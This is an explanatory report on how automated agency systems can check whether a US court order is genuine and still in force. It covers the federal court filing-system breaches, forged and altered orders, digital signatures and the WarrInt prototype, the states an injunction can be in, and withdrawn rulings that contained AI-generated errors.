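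The judiciary confirmed less about the second breach. In *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary’s Case Management System* (7 August 2025), U.S. Courts acknowledged "recent escalated cyberattacks of a sophisticated and persistent nature" but did not name the attackers or describe what they took.

Most of the detail comes from unnamed sources. Bloomberg Government's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases* (2025) reports that the hackers targeted trial courts in at least three of the federal courts' regional circuits. Bloomberg Government's *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025) draws on two people and an internal report that its journalists read in part. According to the internal report, the hackers had access for years, used stolen login details and a flaw in an outdated server, and searched specifically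 for sealed records. The internal report did not identify the hackers, but the two people said investigators had found evidence of a Russian state-sponsored group. The New York Times' *Russia is suspected to be behind breach of federal court filing system* (2025) also reported evidence that Russia was at least partly responsible.

The claim that matters most for automated checks comes from an anonymous source, who told Politico that the breach had altered about a dozen dockets in one court district. CPO Magazine's *Sweeping Security Breach Hits a Federal Court Filing System* repeated it. The judiciary has not publicly confirmed the claim, and nobody has published a list of the dockets or described the changes. The hackers' reported interest in sealed files suggests that they broke in to read documents, but it does not rule out tampering. The claim is plausible, but an agency should not treat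 it as established.

An independent, public review of both breaches might have settled the matter. Senator Ron Wyden asked for one, but the courts' administrative office sidestepped the request (Court Watch, 2025).

Courts first responded to the 2025 attacks by moving sealed files out of the hackers' reach. Several, including the federal trial court in eastern Virginia, ordered lawyers to submit sealed documents on paper. In September 2025, more than 20 courts instead let lawyers file sealed documents in CM/ECF but blocked everyone from viewing them there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025).

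Because of this protection, PACER users may receive a one-page notice in place of a sealed document, telling them to contact the court. Court Watch found that the notice sometimes stayed after a judge had unsealed the document. When its reporter asked clerks in a dozen districts for unsealed files, half replaced the notice with the real document and the others did not reply. Because the notice is a valid PDF, a program that downloads "document 41" could file it as the order. The program needs to recognize the notice and ask a person to contact the clerk.

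### The replacement for CM/ECF

The judiciary was already planning to replace CM/ECF when the 2025 attacks occurred, and it has since sped up the schedule. U.S. Courts' *Judges Outline Accelerated Modernization of Case Management System* (2026) says that six courts are testing the first components in 2026 and that the judiciary expects to finish two to three years earlier than planned. District courts will switch first. The judiciary plans to have the systems for all civil and criminal cases in a secure cloud environment by the end of 2027. It estimates the cost at $700 million to $800 million over six years.

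The most useful promised feature for automated checks is a single search across the federal courts, with docket entries and documents in near real time. This could end the Case Locator's overnight delay and the need to query each court separately. Searches will also be free for noncommercial users.

In June 2026 Wyden and Senator John Kennedy introduced the *Open Courts Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would end PACER's fees and require security upgrades within five to six years, according to Fix the Court (2026), a group that campaigns for more open courts. The group calls the judiciary's own plan a "paper tiger" without oversight from Congress. The courts' target date is earlier than the bill's, but they could easily miss it, since Judge Michael Scudder, who chairs the judiciary's technology committee, calls the project its most complex ever.

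In the meantime, U.S. Courts is changing the current CM/ECF only to fix security problems or comply with new laws. An agency that needs better ways to check orders before 2028 has to build them around the current system.

### How anyone would notice an altered docket

Someone who steals a sealed file may learn an informant's name and put a life at risk, but the court's record remains accurate and agencies can still rely on it. Altering a docket can mislead every office that consults it. In the Ohio case, an intruder could delete entry 41, change "granting" to "denying" or add an entry that cancels the injunction. The agency's software might then resume the terminations and record in its log that it had checked the docket.

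Leiserson (2025), in *What to Make of the U.S. Federal Court Breach(es)*, uses the same distinction to assess the courts' decision to keep CM/ECF running after 2020. Shutting it down might have expelled the intruders but would have interrupted the courts' work. He thinks the choice may have been reasonable while only confidentiality was at stake, but not necessarily if intruders could also change records. He doubts that defenders would easily detect such changes, given how deeply the intruders had penetrated the system.

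The courts' stamp tool offers limited protection because both of the stamps it compares come from CM/ECF. An intruder with enough access might replace the PDF and the original stamp together, and the tool would then report a match. But the intruder could not alter the notices already emailed to lawyers on both sides. An agency that keeps its notices can compare the docket text and stamp in each one with what CM/ECF shows later. For a minute order, the text in the notice may be the only early copy outside the court.

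RECAP can provide another independent copy, but only if somebody captured the docket before the change. Differences can also have innocent causes, because clerks correct wrong dates and replace badly scanned files. A mismatch is therefore a reason to call the clerk, using a phone number that didn't come from the suspect document.

To find changes, a program has to reread old entries as well as fetch new ones. Downloading a full docket costs at most $3 at current prices, so an agency that does this weekly for 10,000 active cases could spend up to $30,000 a week. It might reserve the full check for cases with an injunction in force.

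Courts could make alteration much easier to detect by publishing an append-only log, a record they can add to but can't remove entries from unnoticed. Each evening, a court's computer would calculate a short code, called a hash, from that day's docket entries and the previous day's hash. Changing even one character would produce a different hash. The court would publish each day's hash, and newspapers, law firms and agencies could keep copies.

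If an intruder changed an entry from March, anyone could recalculate the hashes and find that they no longer matched the published ones from March onward. The court would correct mistakes by adding a new entry and leaving the old one in place. Web browsers already use public logs of this kind to help expose fraudulent website certificates. In its March and June 2026 announcements, the judiciary promised stronger security for the new system but did not mention such a log.

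A log would reveal changes to old entries, but it would not reveal a false order that an intruder entered in the normal way with a court employee's stolen login. CM/ECF would stamp the order and e-mail genuine notices to every lawyer in the case. RECAP would copy it, the log would include it, and all the copies would agree. The judge might notice, or a lawyer might call the court. Software could catch the false order only by checking for something that a stolen login doesn't provide, such as a digital signature made with a key that only the judge controls.

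## Whether a document is a genuine court order

An agency that receives court papers may face four kinds of fraud. A forger can write an order from scratch or change the wording of a real one. A dishonest litigant can trick a judge into signing a genuine order. An intruder with a stolen login can enter a false order in the court's register, but this is harder than the other methods because the intruder must first get into the court's computers. A check that catches one kind of fraud can miss another.

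### Forged orders

Most of the evidence comes from libel disputes. When someone sends Google a court order declaring a web page libelous, Google often removes the page from its search results, even though the order usually doesn't require it to. Many of these orders end up in Lumen, a public database of takedown requests at Harvard. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, looked for the cases behind the libel orders in Lumen from 2012 to October 2016 and published the results in *Shenanigans (Internet Takedown Edition)* (2021). He reprinted its introduction in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles*, after someone tried to hide the article with a false copyright claim.

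Volokh found about 700 orders that looked legitimate and over 90 that he believes are forgeries. An earlier Harvard Law School summary gives at least 80 forgeries and includes them in the 700, so the figures don't give an exact forgery rate. The figures also cover only one kind of order, sent mostly to one company. Some of the forgeries seem to be homemade, while others came from "reputation management" firms that charge clients to remove bad publicity. Lumen (2017) reported that the Texas attorney general was suing a California company over a business model based on falsified court orders.

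Google received a forged 2016 judgment from Miami-Dade County that declared a newspaper report about a company called MergeworthRX libelous, and it removed the page from its search results. The case number was real but belonged to an unrelated case, and the company had never sued the reporter. A program that only confirmed that the case number existed would also have accepted the forgery. The program has to open the case and compare its parties and text with those in the document. Volokh thinks Google caught most of the other forgeries by checking them against court records online.

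Forged orders can also put people in danger. In *WarrInt*, a study of forged warrants, the California computer scientists Ukani, Greer and colleagues mention a false search warrant that the phone company Verizon received in September 2023. Verizon complied and gave a woman's address to her stalker. The study also cites an online seller who offered to impersonate police officers for $100 to $250, and a 2024 FBI bulletin about criminals who sent forged legal demands from hijacked government e-mail accounts. An agency therefore can't treat a government e-mail address as proof that an attached order is real.

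### Genuine orders that somebody altered

Michael Arnstein ran a sapphire business in New York. In 2012 he obtained a genuine court order against a former contractor who had disparaged the business online, according to the jewelry trade magazine JCK. When more comments appeared, he allegedly used that order to forge others. He made more than ten between 2014 and 2017, and Google often complied, according to *Businessman Pleads Guilty To Conspiracy To Forge A Federal Judge's Signature*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. The Register's *Bloke fesses up* (2017) compares the real order to a Photoshop template. A judge sentenced him to nine months in prison, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *9 Months in Prison for Forging Court Orders*.

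A forged court order can be made from a document that was not an order. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two past prosecutions for forged court orders in libel takedown cases* describes a man who grew impatient while suing over online posts and turned another document from his case into what looked like an order for search engines to block a list of pages. He pleaded guilty to contempt and got 30 days in jail.

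An altered order can pass checks that a crude forgery would fail, because the judge, the parties and the case number may all be correct. In the Ohio case, the forger's extra sentence about a new bank account changes none of these details, so a program that only extracts them and looks them up would miss it. Detecting it requires comparing the whole text with the court's copy.

### Genuine orders obtained by fraud

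Some of the orders Volokh examined were genuine but came from sham lawsuits. In a typical case, somebody files a libel complaint and then, posing as a defendant who does not exist, files an answer admitting everything and agreeing to an injunction. The judge believes the parties have settled their dispute, signs the order and closes the case.

Volokh found over 30 possible cases of this kind. In roughly another 30, for which he considers the evidence less clear, the defendant seems to have been a real person who falsely claimed to have written the post. About 60 more orders came from cases where the plaintiff made no real attempt to find the defendant, and about 10 targeted government documents or newspaper articles that the defendant had certainly not written. Forgery therefore accounts for fewer than half of the 200 or more orders he considers fraudulent or highly suspicious.

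Examining the document can't reveal this sort of fraud, because the judge really signed the order, the clerk entered it, and the copy matches the docket word for word. Somebody has to investigate the lawsuit itself, for instance by trying to contact the defendant.

Google could decline to act on such an order because it was not a party, but an agency under an injunction generally has to obey until the court sets the order aside. Rule 60 lets the agency ask the court to do that on the ground of fraud. If the agency in the Ohio case discovered that one of the three plaintiffs did not exist, its lawyers should tell the judge at once, while its software continues to protect the recipients. If the software could suspend an injunction on suspicion of fraud, the agency would have a way to overrule the court.

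### False entries in a genuine register

In January 2023 somebody put a false warrant for the arrest of Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes into Brazil's national warrant database. CNJ's *Portaria Presidência N. 3* (2023), the order in which the National Council of Justice opened an inquiry, describes irregular use of login credentials and a fraudulent warrant with the justice as both issuer and target. Police date the intrusion to 4 January, according to STF's *PET 11626 / DF* (2023), a Supreme Federal Court decision.

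The false warrant was unlikely to fool anyone for long, because in it a justice ordered his own arrest. Congresso em Foco reports that police suspect the intruders also inserted 11 false release orders for prisoners. These would have been less conspicuous, and a prison officer who checked one against the national database would have found it there.

In May 2025, the Supreme Court sentenced Carla Zambelli, a member of Congress, to ten years in prison over the intrusion. It gave the hacker Walter Delgatti, who had confessed, eight years and three months (MercoPress' *Brazil* (2025)). Zambelli had left for Italy, and its highest court refused in 2026 to extradite her. According to Veja's *Justiça da Itália barra extradição e aponta parcialidade de Alexandre de Moraes*, the main reason was that Moraes had judged a case in which he was also a victim. The Italian judges reasoned that the warrant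 had damaged his reputation, and they did not dispute that it was false.

In a similar case involving paper orders, Florida's prison system freed Joseph Jenkins and Charles Walker in the autumn of 2013. Both were serving life sentences for murder, but forged orders with Judge Belvin Perry's signature had cut each sentence to 15 years. The forgeries had reached the prison system through the county clerk's office, so they looked like any other court paper. Florida's corrections department then began asking the sentencing judge to confirm early releases.

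Phoning the judge to confirm an order works because she knows whether she cut a murderer's sentence, whatever the court's register contains. But an automated system would soon send her more queries than she could answer. A digital signature is meant to attach her confirmation to the document in advance.

| False order | Comparison with the court's own copy | Check of the judge's digital signature |
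|---|---|---|
| Forged | No matching order | No valid signature |
| Genuine, then altered | The text differs | The signature does not fit the text |
| Obtained by fraud | Exact match | Valid signature |
| False entry in the register | Exact match | No valid signature, unless the intruder also has the judge's key |

### How a digital signature works

A digital signature is a number, not a picture of a name. Federal judges often sign a PDF by adding an image of their handwritten signature, which anyone can copy into another document. Forgers usually do this, according to *Wyden, Tillis and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Combat Counterfeit Court Orders* (2021), from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

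To sign an order digitally, the court's software calculates a hash, or short code, from the file. It then combines the hash with a secret number, the signing key, to produce a signature that accompanies the file. Each signing key has a matching public key, which the court can publish. The recipient's software calculates the hash of the file it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits that hash.

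RSA, an older method still in wide use, does this with remainders. In a toy version, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the signing key is 7. Suppose the hash of the Ohio injunction is 4. The court's software raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides that by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The agency's software raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divides that by 33. The remainder is 4, the same as the hash, so the signature is valid.

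If a forger adds a sentence, the hash changes, say to 9. The old signature still produces 4, so the check fails. To sign the new text, he needs the private key, 7. He could work it out here by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Subtracting one from each factor and multiplying gives 2 × 10 = 20, and 7 is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when he multiplies it by the public exponent, 3, and divides by 20. Real RSA keys use numbers with more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor a properly made one.

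The arithmetic shows only that the signer had the matching key. A forger can make his own pair of keys and claim that they belong to Judge Smith. To prevent this, the court needs a certificate, which is a statement that a given public key belongs to a given person. An organization that the recipient already trusts issues the certificate and signs it with its own key. The offices, rules and software used to issue certificates, and to cancel them when somebody loses a key, are called a public key infrastructure, or PKI.

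A valid signature with a valid certificate proves that nobody has changed the file since someone signed it with the key that the certificate assigns to the judge. It doesn't prove that the judge used the key. Reiniger and Francoeur (2010), in *Justice and Sheriff*, compare a signing key to an official seal. American courts accept a sealed public document as evidence without a witness because they assume that only the officer controls the seal. Reiniger and Francoeur also argue that proof of authenticity needs a reliable time as well as an identity and an unchanged text. A separate time-stamping service can supply the time by signing the file's hash together with the date and hour.

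American courts have long had access to all this. John Facciola, a magistrate judge in Washington, digitally signed an order on 26 August 2009, which a press release in Dark Reading (2009) called the first in US history. A notary had checked his identity, and his signing key was on a USB device that also required a PIN, so someone who stole only his court password could not have used it to sign an order. Malicious software on his computer might still have replaced the file he meant to sign with a different one.

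### The 2021 bill

In July 2021 Senators Ron Wyden, Thom Tillis and Sheldon Whitehouse introduced the *Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act of 2021* (U.S. Senate, 2021). Wyden said that technology policy had many hard problems but "this isn't one of them". Volokh, Yelp, Public Citizen and the Free Law Project supported the bill. According to the bill, the Government Publishing Office already digitally signs every bill on Congress's website, and a subpoena from the federal cybersecurity agency is invalid without a digital signature.

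The bill covered several types of order, including wiretap orders, search warrants and orders to remove online content. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would have had to propose technical standards, and the courts' administrative office to issue them, within two years. At least one trial court in each federal circuit would have started signing orders within two years of the standards, and all federal courts within four. Two years after that last deadline, federal courts could no longer have issued covered orders without a valid signature. If Congress had passed the bill on the day it was introduced, this ban would have begun by July 2029, or by July 2031 if the judiciary had used its option to delay.

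State and tribal courts would have had a strong incentive to join, because courts elsewhere would no longer have had to recognize their unsigned orders. The federal government would have offered every court a free signing service and a website where anyone could check a signature. If one court's signing system failed, the attorney general could have vouched for its orders in person. If five or more courts' systems failed, the chief justice could have waived the requirement for 30 days at a time.

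The bill would also have removed some of a company's legal protection if it handed over data in response to an unsigned order, and would have protected anyone who ignored such an order from liability. These rules make sense for a phone company that receives warrants from thousands of police departments.

But the bill would have done little for a government agency subject to an injunction, because it applied only to orders directed at someone other than a party to the case. The Ohio agency is a party, so the judge could still have issued her injunction unsigned. Excluding parties was probably wise, given the rule on liability. An agency that disliked an injunction should not be able to ignore it just because a clerk's signing software was down.

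The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023, and Congress has not enacted a replacement.

### WarrInt, a signature that survives paper

In a study prepared for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Ukani and colleagues asked why courts had not adopted digital signatures, an established technology. They interviewed judges, clerks, federal agents, prosecutors and the staff who handle warrants at large internet companies. They found that signing is harder than Wyden suggested, because any change to a file invalidates an ordinary digital signature, and American courts change their files constantly.

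A federal warrant may start as a PDF. The clerk prints it, the judge signs it in ink, and somebody scans the signed copy. The clerk then changes the signed document by adding a case number and perhaps a seal. An agent may fax it to the company. Some agents have filed screenshots of a warrant instead of the warrant itself. Any of these steps would destroy or invalidate an ordinary digital signature, although the warrant still authorizes the same search.

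WarrInt, a research prototype, signs the words of a warrant instead of the file. After the judge signs the warrant, software at the court reads each page with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of text into characters. It lists every word with its position on the page, signs the list, and prints the list and signature as a dense barcode on an extra page at the end. The company that receives the warrant scans the barcode and checks the signature. Its software then reads the pages again and draws a box around any text that differs from the signed list. An analyst decides whether each difference matters, because a changed case number is harmless but a changed e-mail address would lead to a search of the wrong person's account.

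To test this, the researchers collected 257 warrants and similar documents from PACER. They used 127, from 25 trial courts, while developing the software and kept the other 130 for testing. Only two of the 257 were in exactly the form a company would receive. They had to remove pages from most of the others, and assembled 96 from several filings.

They then attacked the documents by changing identifiers, such as e-mail addresses, after WarrInt had made the barcode. In some documents they replaced the whole identifier with random characters, and in others they changed a single letter to one that OCR software often confuses with it, which is the hardest case for a system that relies on OCR. WarrInt missed 3 of 640 altered identifiers, about 0.5 percent. Two were the same change, from "agent" to "agcnt", in the digital and scanned versions of one document. In the third, "i" became "l" on a scanned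 page. Each of these documents contained the altered identifier at least twice, and WarrInt flagged another instance, so it still flagged every altered document.

WarrInt wrongly flagged something about once in 50 pages when a document stayed digital throughout, but about 2.2 times a page on average after the document was printed and scanned at a fairly low resolution. The test documents averaged between five and six pages, so a scanned warrant might average a dozen false flags. However, more than half of the scanned test pages had none, and a few very bad pages accounted for much of the total. Most of the flags on the worst pages occurred because software had grouped the words into the wrong lines.

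An analyst can dismiss most false flags at a glance, but those that involve an identifier, such as an e-mail address, are harder. In a sample of 100 scanned documents with at least one false flag, 20 had a false flag involving an identifier. In eight of those 20, OCR had read the "@" in an e-mail address as an "a". A program that automatically rejected every flagged document would refuse many genuine warrants.

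These are strong results for a prototype, but they concern warrants, not injunctions. The researchers altered only identifiers, whereas adding a "not" or changing a date can change an injunction's meaning. WarrInt should flag such changes because it compares all the text, but nobody has measured how reliably it does. Injunctions can also be much longer than warrants. WarrInt's data took up an average of 1.5 kilobytes per page, and one barcode page holds about 16 kilobytes, so the thirty-page Ohio order would need about three barcode pages.

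Adoption would be gradual, because each federal trial court manages its own technology. Until every court used the system, a forger could leave out the barcode page or claim that his order came from a court that hadn't adopted the system. The researchers suggest that courts announce a starting date, after which recipients could treat a missing barcode as a warning. They have not tested the system with clerks or company analysts, or on folded or coffee-stained pages.

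The largest gap is the lack of a public key infrastructure (PKI) for verifying judges' signatures. The Justice Department already gives each federal prosecutor an identity card with a signing key and a certificate, but the federal courts have no equivalent for judges. WarrInt's prototype puts the signer's public key in the barcode, which is enough for an experiment but would let a forger use his own key. One key for each court would be easier to set up than one for each judge, and WarrInt treats that as an acceptable temporary measure.

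Who controls the key matters even more for false entries. In the researchers' plan, the document is signed automatically when the clerk files it, because this adds the least work. But an intruder with a clerk's stolen login might get a valid signature on a false order. The study explicitly excludes attacks by dishonest judges and clerks, and its design seems to offer little protection against an intruder impersonating them inside the court's system. Facciola's USB device would offer more, but would add a step for every judge on every order. For warrants, where most known attackers send fakes from outside, the clerk's key is probably good enough. For an order that makes an agency pay out money or release a prisoner, the extra step seems worth it.

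### Clerks, portals and the European system

Without signatures, the obvious way to check an order is to ask the court. Volokh advises anyone who receives a takedown order to look for it on the docket before acting. For a public federal order, this takes little effort and works well against forgeries and alterations. If an agency is a party to the case, its lawyers can download the court's copy and disregard the attachment.

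Checking with the court clerk works badly for sealed orders, which include most criminal warrants. Because clerks can't confirm these, Ukani and colleagues concluded that a warrant must itself contain proof that it is genuine. Volokh noticed the same problem with sealed orders that clear a person's criminal record, since the court can tell the recipient at most that the file is sealed. He proposes a service that would let someone with a copy ask the court whether it matches the original, without revealing anything that person hadn't already seen.

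Some courts run online portals that do something similar. The Brazilian Supreme Court's decision on the warrant database includes a web address, a code and a password that let a reader retrieve the court's own copy. In Singapore, the courts' Authentic Court Orders service lets the recipient of an order scan a QR code, or enter the order's details on a website, and compare their copy with the court's. An employee can use such a portal without understanding certificates, and it doesn't matter if the copy she received has been scanned or stained, because she reads the court's copy.

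A portal has weaknesses that a signature does not. A forger can print a QR code that leads to an imitation of the court's website, so a program should accept only the court's known address. The portal must also be online, while software that has the certificates can check a signature during an outage. Because the portal displays what is in the register, it will show a false entry as genuine. Brazil's Supreme Court signs its decisions and offers a portal, but neither would help an official who relied on a warrant database that accepted entries without a judge's signature.

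The European Union has chosen a more centralized approach for one type of order. Its e-Evidence Regulation, with a starting date of 18 August 2026, lets a judicial authority in one member state order an internet company in another to hand over data. The authority can sign the order with a "qualified" electronic signature, which is backed by a certificate from an EU-authorized provider. It can then send the order through a secure network that checks certificates across borders. The recipient can check the signature in ordinary PDF software.

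This solves the problem that WarrInt leaves open, because the keys, certificates and legal rules already exist. It also avoids paper. But only five of the 27 member states had met their legal obligations by February 2026, according to Ukani and colleagues, and Denmark does not take part. Companies must also still accept orders through the older channels, so a forger can avoid the secure one. Like the American bill, the system serves companies that hold evidence, not agencies that a court has ordered to change their behavior.

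Ukani and colleagues doubt that the United States will build anything similar soon. Its courts are independent of one another, and their procedures change slowly. The federal rule on search warrants dates from 1946, and more than 30 years passed before it allowed an agent to swear to an application remotely. It took another 34 years to allow electronic delivery of warrants. When Congress gave electronic signatures the same legal force as handwritten ones in 2000, it exempted court documents.

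If a court signs its orders digitally, the agency's software should check the signature, and the agency should contact the court if the check fails. If the court doesn't sign its orders, a missing signature isn't evidence of forgery, and the agency has to rely on the court's own copy. Before carrying out an order it can't undo, such as a release or a large payment to a new account, the agency should also confirm the order with the judge's chambers, as Florida's prisons learned to do.

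### Genuine orders that no longer bind

A digital signature covers the text as it stood when the judge signed it. If an appeals court vacates the Ohio injunction in December, the signature on the June order will still pass the check, because the file, the hash and the key have not changed. The court could make the check fail by canceling the judge's certificate, but that would cast doubt on every other order she had signed with the same key. A portal could show that the order is no longer in force, if someone at the court updates it. The signed PDF on the agency's server would still look valid, and an employee who found it there would have to ask the court whether the order was still in force.

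## Whether an order is still in force

Whether an order still binds depends on what has happened since the judge signed it. The judge may have changed its terms, a higher court may have suspended it, or it may have expired without anyone filing anything. A yes-or-no field for each injunction can't represent these events, so a database needs to record each injunction's current state and the event that caused it.

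A court order can be delayed, in force, suspended, or ended. It is delayed if the judge has signed it but set a later starting date, often to give the losing side time to appeal. It is in force if it binds now. It is suspended if a court has stayed it, and it can come back into force when the stay ends. It has ended if it has expired or a court has canceled or replaced it, and only a new ruling can revive it.

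| Event | Change of state | Where the record appears |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | In force to ended | Nowhere, except for the end date in the order itself |
| Modification | Still in force, with new terms | Trial court's docket |
| Stay by the trial judge | In force to suspended | Trial court's docket |
| Stay by an appeals court | In force to suspended | Appeals court's docket, under another case number |
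| End of a stay | Suspended to in force | Docket of the court that granted the stay, or nowhere if the stay had an end date |
| Vacatur by the trial judge | In force to ended | Trial court's docket |
| Reversal or vacatur on appeal | In force to ended, usually some weeks after the decision | Appeals court's docket, then the trial court's |
| Replacement by a new order or a final judgment | Old order ended, new one in force | Trial court's docket, sometimes with no mention of the old order |
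| Settlement | In force to ended, once the case closes or the judge lifts the order | Trial court's docket, sometimes only as a filing by the lawyers |

A temporary restraining order expires under Rule 65(b)(2) without a docket entry, so a program that waits for an entry will treat the order as binding indefinitely. The program should calculate the end date when the order arrives, then monitor the docket for an extension.

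An administrative stay briefly suspends an order while appeals judges consider a request for a longer stay. In March 2024, one took effect and ended within a day. A trial judge had issued an injunction blocking SB4, a Texas law that lets state police arrest people for entering the country illegally. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, had entered an administrative stay of the injunction, but the Supreme Court had put that stay on hold. On the afternoon of 19 March, the Supreme Court let the stay take effect, so Texas could enforce the law. Late that night the Fifth Circuit ended the stay, and Texas had to stop. A program that checked the injunction only at midnight would have missed the hours when it was suspended.

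An appeals court's final decision usually takes effect when the court issues its mandate, the formal document that returns the case to the trial court. The court does this after it publishes its opinion and enters judgment. Appellate Rule 41, reprinted in the Second Circuit's *FRAP 41. Mandate; Contents; Issuance and Effective Date; Stay*, requires the mandate to issue 7 days after the time to ask for a rehearing runs out, or 7 days after the court refuses one. The mandate "is effective when issued", according to OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 41*.

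A committee note in Justia's *Rule 41* explains that the parties in a civil case involving the federal government have 45 days to ask for a rehearing, up from 14 under an older rule. A reversal may therefore take more than seven weeks to end an injunction against an agency. The appeals court can shorten or extend the wait, and its judges sometimes have the clerk hold the mandate even when nobody has asked for a rehearing. If the full court agrees to rehear the case, it usually vacates the first decision, which then never takes effect.

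A settlement doesn't end an injunction by itself. But in an ordinary lawsuit, the parties can close the case without a judge's order by signing and filing a joint dismissal. A preliminary injunction ends with the case, so a program that looks only for judges' orders would miss the dismissal that ended it. Closing a class action like the Ohio case this way generally requires the judge's approval. The judge may also turn the settlement into a consent decree, a new order that binds like any other injunction.

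### The Ohio injunction from May to February

Suppose the judge in the Ohio case first issues a temporary restraining order on Friday, 22 May 2026, without hearing from the agency. The order bars terminations for late forms and expires at 5 p.m. on 5 June. That afternoon, before the order expires, she announces and signs the preliminary injunction, which continues the ban and gives the agency until 15 June to restore payments.

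The agency appeals on 10 June. On 12 June the appeals court enters an administrative stay of the whole injunction. On 26 June it ends that stay and suspends, for the rest of the appeal, only the command to restore payments. On 3 August the trial judge lets the agency hold the required hearings by telephone. The appeals court vacates the injunction on 15 December. Nobody asks for a rehearing, and the mandate issues on 5 February 2027.

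| Date of the check | May the agency cut off an Ohio recipient for a late form without offering a hearing? | Must it restore earlier payments? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | No | No, the judge has not ordered it yet |
| 6 June | No | Yes, by 15 June |
| 11 June | No | Yes, by 15 June |
| 13 June | Yes, as far as this order is concerned | Not for now |
| 1 July | No | Not for now |
| 4 August | No, but the hearing can be by telephone | Not for now |
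| 16 December | No | Not for now |
| 6 February | Yes, as far as this order is concerned | No |

As of 11 June, the agency has appealed, but the order is still in force. As of 13 June, the appeals court has stayed the order, but the trial court's docket may look the same as it did two days earlier because the stay is on the appeals court's docket. A program that checks only the trial court's docket will wrongly continue to hold the terminations.

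On 16 December, the injunction still binds the agency, and will for another 51 days, because the mandate hasn't issued. This date is the easiest to get wrong because the opinion vacating the injunction is already public, and newspapers may have reported that the agency won. If the agency can't wait, its lawyers can ask the appeals court to issue the mandate sooner.

From 26 June, the injunction's ban is in force but its command to restore payments is not, so a system has to record the status of each command separately. It also has to refer some consequences of a change in status to a lawyer. For example, if the appeals court had ended its stay on 26 June without suspending anything, the 15 June deadline would already have passed, and somebody would have had to ask the judge for a new one.

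### Obedience until a court lifts the order

Under Rule 62(c), reprinted in Justia's *Rule 62. Stay of Proceedings to Enforce a Judgment*, an appeal alone doesn't suspend an injunction, so the losing party must ask for a stay. Rule 62(g), in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, preserves the power of an appeals court or one of its judges to suspend, modify or restore an injunction during an appeal.

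The duty to obey an injunction holds even when the injunction is probably wrong. In 1963 civil rights leaders, including Martin Luther King Jr., defied a state judge's injunction by marching in Birmingham, Alabama. The Supreme Court upheld their contempt convictions by five votes to four in *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), because they had marched without first asking a court to lift the injunction. Two years later the Court found the parade ordinance behind the injunction unconstitutional, but its earlier ruling stood.

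If every party could decide for itself whether an injunction was valid, the injunction would protect nobody from a party that disagreed with it. The dissenters in *Walker* objected, with good reason, that a protest can lose its point if the marchers have to wait for a court, so a bad injunction can do its damage before anyone reverses it. The majority left room for exceptions, such as an order that is transparently invalid. But a government agency has a weaker case for an exception than a group of marchers, because it has lawyers who can ask for an emergency stay within hours.

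When the record is unclear, the system should keep the injunction's restrictions in place until a lawyer finds the ruling that lifted them. One reason is that obeying a suspended injunction for too long may cost the benefits agency some payments, but disregarding one that is still in force risks contempt. The litigation over the flights to El Salvador showed that this risk can outlast the order.

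### Rulings that judges withdrew after AI errors

An order can be binding even if some of its contents are invented. On 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate of the federal trial court in Jackson, Mississippi, temporarily barred state officials from enforcing a ban on diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools and universities. His order named people who weren't parties, quoted words that weren't in the law and cited four people's declarations that weren't in the record. After the state's lawyers pointed out the errors, he replaced the order without explaining them, according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*.

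That same month, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a decision in a securities fraud case that contained invented quotations. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* describes the letters both judges later wrote to explain what had happened. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for research, and a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft Wingate's order. FedScoop reports that both drafts went onto the docket before anyone reviewed them.

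In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit found that Wingate's replacement order still cited a case that does not exist, and that he had incorporated the order into a later preliminary injunction. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes the opinion at length. The court criticized "sloppy edicts based on falsehoods and fabrications", as quoted in Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), and sent the case back for a different judge to hear.

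A digital signature would not have revealed the errors in these orders, because real judges issued them. A program that checked citations might have found the errors within minutes, but it could not have treated Wingate's order as void. The order bound state officials until he replaced it. Such a program should alert the agency's lawyers, who can ask the judge to correct or suspend the order.

The replacement also left the record incomplete. Fox News' *Apparent AI mistakes force two judges to retract separate rulings* reports that the state asked the court to restore the original order to the docket so that the appeals judges would have a complete file. A program that first downloaded the docket in August might therefore have found only the second order and been unable to determine what the state had to do in July. An agency should keep every version it receives, with the dates each was in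 force. It should also link each order to any other order it incorporates, because the text of the Mississippi injunction alone did not include everything the judge had adopted.

### Canceled warrants in police computers

Police have dealt for decades with computers that still list court orders after a judge has canceled them. A warrant is an order that authorizes an officer to arrest someone and bring them before a judge, according to the National Center for State Courts' *Warrant and Disposition Management Project* (2013). Because a warrant gives the government a power it would otherwise lack, an officer who is unsure whether it is still valid should not make the arrest yet. An injunction usually restrains the government, so an agency should keep obeying it when unsure whether it is still in force.

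In January 1991 Phoenix police stopped Isaac Evans for driving the wrong way on a one-way street. The computer in the patrol car showed a warrant for his arrest, so police arrested him and then found marijuana. A court had canceled the warrant 17 days earlier, but the sheriff's office still listed it, apparently because nobody at the court had told the office. The court's chief clerk testified that this kind of error happened once every three or four years, though she could count only the errors that somebody had noticed.

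The Supreme Court let prosecutors use marijuana as evidence in *Arizona v. Evans* (1995). The exclusionary rule, which can keep illegally obtained evidence out of a trial, exists mainly to deter police misconduct, and the majority doubted that it would deter mistakes by court clerks.

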